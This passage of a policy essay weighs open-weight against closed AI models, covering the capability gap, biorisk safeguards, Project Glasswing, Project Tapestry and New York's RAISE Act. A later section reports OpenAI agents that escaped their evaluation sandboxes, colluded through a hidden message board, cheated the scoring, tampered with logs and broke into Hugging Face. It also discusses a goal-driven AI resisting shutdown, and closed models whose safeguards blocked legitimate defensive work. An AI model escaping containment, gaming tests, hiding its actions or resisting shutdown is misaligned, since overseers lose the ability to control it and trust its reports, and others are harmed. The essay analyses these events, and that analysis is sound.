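The gap widens again until the next open release. By December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model but was now 93 days behind. Raschka could count only public models, so the gap with the models companies keep private is larger. Hugging Face's fall 2026 report gives a similar range of 2 to 5 months, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026).

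These figures suggest roughly when open models might have become a concern in biology. On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with new safeguards against helping people make biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not shown that the model could give serious help to somebody with basic training, but it could no longer rule this out. Bengio, Molchanovskyi and colleagues (2025) noted in *International AI Safety Report 2025* that by November, three leading developers had strengthened their safeguards after their own tests left similar doubts. Adding Hugging Face's 2 to 5 months to Anthropic's date gives late July to late October 2025.

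That date is doubtful because the lag comes from general tests, and open models may be much weaker in science than in programming. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, Kimi K3 solved 69% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5 solved 70%. 凤凰网 reported that on Terminal-Bench-Science, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13%, and most of the other open models scored below 10%. The test is not about weapons, and V4.1 Flash is not the strongest open model, but a gap that large is hard to reconcile with a delay of a few months. OpenAI's study also gives reason to doubt the date. In August 2025, within the predicted period, its retrained open model still performed worse than a closed model from April that had not reached OpenAI's own threshold.

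Even if open models took three times as long to catch up in biology as Hugging Face's upper figure, they would have done so after 15 months, in August 2026. The lag would have to exceed 18 months for the date still to be in the future. So the best open models have quite possibly reached the level at which Anthropic first thought extra safeguards necessary. It is uncertain how much models at that level help with misuse. Anthropic acted because it could not rule out serious help, and Hong and colleagues found little benefit to beginners from models of about that generation. There is no comparable trial yet with the open models of late 2026.

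### Attackers, defenders and Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried a compromise between releasing a model openly and keeping it to itself. In April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to large technology companies, the Linux Foundation and other organisations that maintain important software. This approach, called staged access, gives selected users a powerful model before any wider release. The organisations could use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers had anything as good.

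A head start matters in software security because defenders have more work to do than attackers. An attacker needs only one flaw that works, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a repair, test it and install it on every affected computer. The attacker can therefore be ready first if both receive a model on the same day. If the defender receives it three months earlier, many of the flaws may be fixed by the time the attacker starts looking.

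The advantage is temporary, though, and it goes to the people Anthropic selects. A small company or volunteer maintainer outside the project has to wait for someone else's fixes. Defenders may also want a model they can run on their own machines, so that they don't have to send private code to another company and the developer can't cut them off during an emergency. The Open Secure AI Alliance, which includes IBM, supports using both open and closed models. In *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, NVIDIA argues that defenders need the best of both, and that security depends on permissions, logs and other controls around a model as well as on its weights.

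IBM went further in July 2026 by signing Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Davison (2026), in *Anthropic lays out its position on Open Weights*, lists Nvidia, Meta and Palantir among the other signatories. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied within days in a statement published by the company. He opposed a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous abilities "a public good", but rejected the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic would gain from tighter scrutiny of its open competitors. However, a test that applied equally to Anthropic's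 own models would be a poor way to protect them from competition.

Amodei's main example was biology. He fears that a capable model could help an attacker quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years even in the best case. If he is right, staged access like Glasswing's would do little against biological attacks. A software company can fix a flaw and distribute the fix within weeks, but nobody can develop, manufacture and administer a vaccine in the three months before an open model catches up. The developer would therefore have to decide before releasing the weights whether the model is safe enough, based on how it behaves with its guardrails removed.

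## Control by a few companies and the risk of losing control of AI

Puri considers it dangerous in itself for a handful of companies to make some of the most important decisions about AI, as they will if developers alone decide whether their models are safe to release.

### Puri's case against "a few players"

Puri told The Deep View that the trouble starts when "only a few players", whether states or private companies, control the technology and push others out. He compared them to a mansion owner who wants to prohibit new building to keep the price high. He said history had shown how such control turns out, but gave no example.

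His mansion comparison is about price, and open weights help lower prices because any company with the hardware can run a public model and compete to sell access to it. The signatories of the open letter that Microsoft published in July 2026 added a safety argument. They wrote that if much of the economy relies on a few closed models, each becomes a single point of failure. An organisation with its own copy of a model can keep working when a supplier has a breach or changes its terms.

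Releasing weights for free does much less to spread the ability to build the next model, which takes chips, data and skilled staff. If Moonshot AI stopped publishing its Kimi models, everyone who had downloaded one could keep using it, but few of them could train a successor. Yann LeCun, the AI Alliance's chief science advisor, makes this objection on the group's *Project Tapestry* page: "Most of the world downloads the result. Almost no one shapes the process."

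Public computers might narrow the gap. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes training a model with about one trillion parameters on shared public machines in Europe. Engineers had thought this unfeasible, partly because the connections between chips were slow. The model is a "mixture of experts", which uses only some of its parameters for each token, so it needs less computing power than its size suggests. Frontier developers also need a great deal of training data and many experimental runs, and they do not have to share their machines with other users.

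### Project Tapestry

The Alliance's answer to LeCun's objection is Project Tapestry, which it launched in April 2026. The Alliance wants universities, companies and governments to jointly train a model that none of them could afford alone and that outperforms every other model.

The training happens in rounds. A central team sends the current base model to each partner. The partner trains its copy on its own data, which can stay on its own computers, and sends back only the changes to the weights. The central team combines everyone's changes into an improved base and sends that out for the next round. In the simplest version, if one partner's training moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.54 and another's moves it to 0.48, the new base gets the average, 0.51. Any partner can also turn the base into a separate model that it owns and controls.

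Averaging is not enough when the partners are strangers, since one of them could send back a harmful change. Dean Wampler of IBM, who helps lead the design, wants reviewers like those in open-source software, a full record of contributions, and a way to undo a single partner's change, according to the AI Alliance's *A report from the first Project Tapestry planning workshop in Paris*. The design would give partners a way to send improvements back, which ordinary open-weight releases lack. But undoing a change may be hard, because every later round will have built on it.

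In the project's first milestone, a small one that the AI Alliance completed on September 1, 2026, four sites in India, Australia and the United States trained and tuned shared models without moving any training data. When a site lost its connection, the others kept going. But halving the number of times the sites merged their weights, with the total amount of training held constant, made the result about a third worse. This is a difficulty for a project with distant partners, because frequent merging needs fast, reliable connections.

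Unequal hardware caused another problem. The Indian site had more computing power than the Australian one, so it finished processing its data first and merged only a couple of updates from its partner. If that pattern continues, the best-equipped members will gain the least from the arrangement and have the least reason to stay.

A separate experiment tested whether further training on culturally specific text would make a model reflect local values. The training changed the model's answers to surveys about values but did not significantly change its behaviour in open-ended use. The Alliance published this failure along with the successes, which is the sort of disclosure Puri asks for.

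Nobody has yet shown that the method works at the frontier. The next milestone was to move from two partners to many between September and November. The Alliance plans a small base model of its own by the end of 2026 and a frontier-scale attempt no earlier than summer 2027, if it has enough computing power, data and money by then. Anthony Annunziata told the Paris workshop that the members' main difficulty was organising what they already had, but the session's list of four obstacles included both computing power and funding. Tapestry can pool only the chips that the partners already have.

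The Alliance also makes Tapestry's progress depend on technical results and partners' commitments. The published conditions do not include safety, and the partners can do their own safety work locally. If Tapestry did produce an open frontier model, that model could be misused like any other.

It also would not necessarily reduce the power of states, the other "players" who worried Puri. A government that owns its model can align the model with its own priorities, and some Chinese developers have already trained open-weight models to suppress facts about Tiananmen Square. Ganesh Ramakrishnan, who leads the Indian partner BharatGen, argued for a better standard in a November 2026 post on the AI Alliance's blog, saying that national AI should be "a glass box" and that keeping it within a country's borders is not enough.

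### Meta's freedom to change its mind

Christopher Nguyễn, Tapestry's chief architect, told the AI Alliance workshop that partners should be safe from having things "yanked" away when somebody changes a business model. Companies that build on Meta's models don't have that protection. Meta released Llama 4 with public weights in April 2025. Three months later, however, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in his letter *Personal Superintelligence* that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

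Meta signed the July 2026 letter in favour of open weights, but the signatories did not promise to release anything, so its signature is weak evidence of what it will do with its strongest models. Google and OpenAI also signed, although both offer mostly closed models, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) pointed out. Users can keep the Llama models they have, but Meta decides whether to release the next one. This is a serious limitation of open weights for anyone worried about a few companies controlling AI.

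### Whether existential risk requires consciousness

In the interview with The Deep View, Krietzberg raised the paperclip problem, a thought experiment in which someone tells a powerful AI to make paperclips and it kills everyone because people might stop it. Puri answered that he and IBM were "not in the camp of existential risk". He said that something would have to be conscious to pose such a risk, and that consciousness is not well understood. He added that however good today's models get at predicting the next token, "it's still a next token".

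He did not explain why the danger would require consciousness. He may have meant that a machine without feelings cannot want anything, and so has no reason to resist people. But the paperclip machine needs no feelings to do so, only a goal, a way to predict which actions will serve it, and the means to carry them out. If it predicts that being switched off will mean fewer paperclips, it will favour actions that keep it running, just as a chess program defends its king without being afraid of losing it.

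Puri came close to this point earlier in the interview. He recalled that after a computer beat Garry Kasparov at chess, people dismissed the win as brute force rather than intelligence. "Output is the same, by the way," he said. Likewise, the harm an AI system does is the same whether it results from brute force or intelligence.

The remark about tokens describes how a model produces its output but does not limit what that output can do, since tokens can spell out a command that a computer then runs. Puri had already explained that an agent breaks a task into steps, uses tools, compares the results with the request, and revises its plan until they appear to match. He considered this a great advance on models that simply answer a question. This process can also fairly be described as pursuing a goal, whether or not the agent is conscious.

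None of this shows that an AI catastrophe is near, because to cause one, a system would also have to be able to overcome people's attempts to stop it. Puri's point that errors multiply over a long task is more relevant here. In early 2025, it was a good reason to doubt that agents could carry out a long, complicated plan.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face discovered that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI then revealed that the attackers were its own AI agents, which had escaped from a test of their hacking skills.

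METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The agents were supposed to work separately, each in its own sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. According to UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Redwood's Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents found a way to cheat on every task in the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how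 the test was scored, although early reports said they broke in to steal the answers.

This is strong evidence against Puri's claim about consciousness, at least as a general rule about harm. The investigators could explain the attack without deciding whether the agents felt anything. The agents broke into another company to get a good score. The paperclip machine would behave the same way, with far more at stake.

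The attack also weakens the argument that errors multiply over the steps of a task. A single agent that makes a mistake at step twelve may never finish, but when hundreds of agents share their results, one agent's mistake matters less because the others can continue from whatever worked.

It is much weaker evidence of a threat to humanity, because the agents pursued a narrow goal and people regained control. An excerpt in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* shows that at least one agent refused to join in after concluding that another agent's uploads were malicious, but one agent's refusal does not help much if hundreds of others go ahead.

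Puri had identified this kind of problem himself. He told Foreign Press USA that governance of agents working together was "not there yet at all" and named autonomous systems as the biggest challenge ahead. He is right, which makes his confidence about existential risk harder to justify. If nobody knows how to govern groups of agents, people are safe from them only while the agents are too weak to do serious damage.

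The break-in also supports his complaint about companies that ask for trust. OpenAI failed to contain its own models, and the public depended on OpenAI for much of its information about the incident. Two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at the company's offices for a total of six days, and they focused on a week that OpenAI had defined as the period of the incident. A commenter on the forum version of the report criticised the restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American plane crashes.

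METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, not just OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log these incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the findings.

That would give outsiders more oversight without releasing any weights. Releasing the weights would not have prevented the break-in, which happened during a company's internal testing. It would have let more researchers study why the agents behaved as they did, but it would also have let anyone run the same agents without a sandbox.

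The best argument for open weights comes from the experience of the victim, Hugging Face. It first tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards failed to distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the work. It then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026). Hugging Face needed a model that no other company could stop it from using.

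### The AI Alliance and New York's RAISE Act

The Alliance's best-known political fight was over New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The original bill would have barred developers from deploying in the state any model that posed an unreasonable risk of death or injury. In a letter to the legislature's leaders, the AI Alliance (2025) called this "a de facto ban" on releasing large open models, because their developers cannot foresee or prevent everything users might do. Encode, an advocacy group that supported the bill, replied that nothing in the bill was incompatible with open-source AI. The security requirements applied only to models within the developer's control, and the bill did not address responsibility for modified versions.

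The Alliance had a reasonable worry about liability, but it also opposed the bill's transparency requirements, arguing that the mandatory safety plans would create "layers of busy work". Puri's employer co-founded the Alliance, and this opposition fits badly with his objection to developers who refuse to explain what they are doing, since the bill would have made them explain some of it.

The Alliance also ran an advertising campaign against the bill, according to *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a weaker version in December 2025. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) explain in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI* that this version no longer bans deploying unreasonably risky models. Its strictest rules apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue and models trained with more than 10^26 calculations.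 These companies must publish how they test their models and reduce risks, follow what they publish, and report serious incidents to the state. These rules still allow developers to release their models' weights.

The final law also covers models that a company uses only internally, which matters after an accident like OpenAI's. Its main weakness is that it gives officials no guidance on how to analyse the reports they receive. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. On November 17, 2026, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce it, and large developers can already register, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

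### Other positions on open weights

More than 270 companies and organisations had signed the July 2026 letter by August 3. Microsoft's published list includes the AI Alliance's founders but not the Alliance itself. The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but they oppose a ban. They also want the government to help startups and researchers get computing power, which would do more to reduce concentration than releasing another model.

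The Open Secure AI Alliance aims more narrowly to give defenders open tools, and Hugging Face's experience is a good argument for doing so. Nvidia launched the alliance three days after the letter. It also stands to gain, because every additional model increases demand for its chips, as Axios noted.

Anthropic did not sign the letter. In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei called for mandatory safety tests, keeping powerful chips away from authoritarian governments, and stopping "industrial-scale distillation", which means training a model on a huge number of another model's answers. The letter's signatories defend ordinary distillation as a legitimate technique and would deal with unlawful copying through narrower rules. The dispute affects how concentrated the industry becomes, because distillation is one of the cheaper ways for a smaller developer to catch up. The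 law firm Mishcon de Reya warned in *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* that restricting access may favour large AI companies and would not keep advanced abilities from sophisticated attackers. It prefers rules based on what a model can do, which is close to Amodei's proposal for testing.

Some people inside the leading companies are more worried about the pace of development. Willison (2026) reported in *Open letters about AI development* that 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* on July 28. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the speed of automated AI research. Amodei signed it, as did Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, which had backed the letter for open weights. The two positions are compatible for now, but the most capable open models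 would make a slowdown harder to enforce, because anyone with a copy and enough chips could continue the research.
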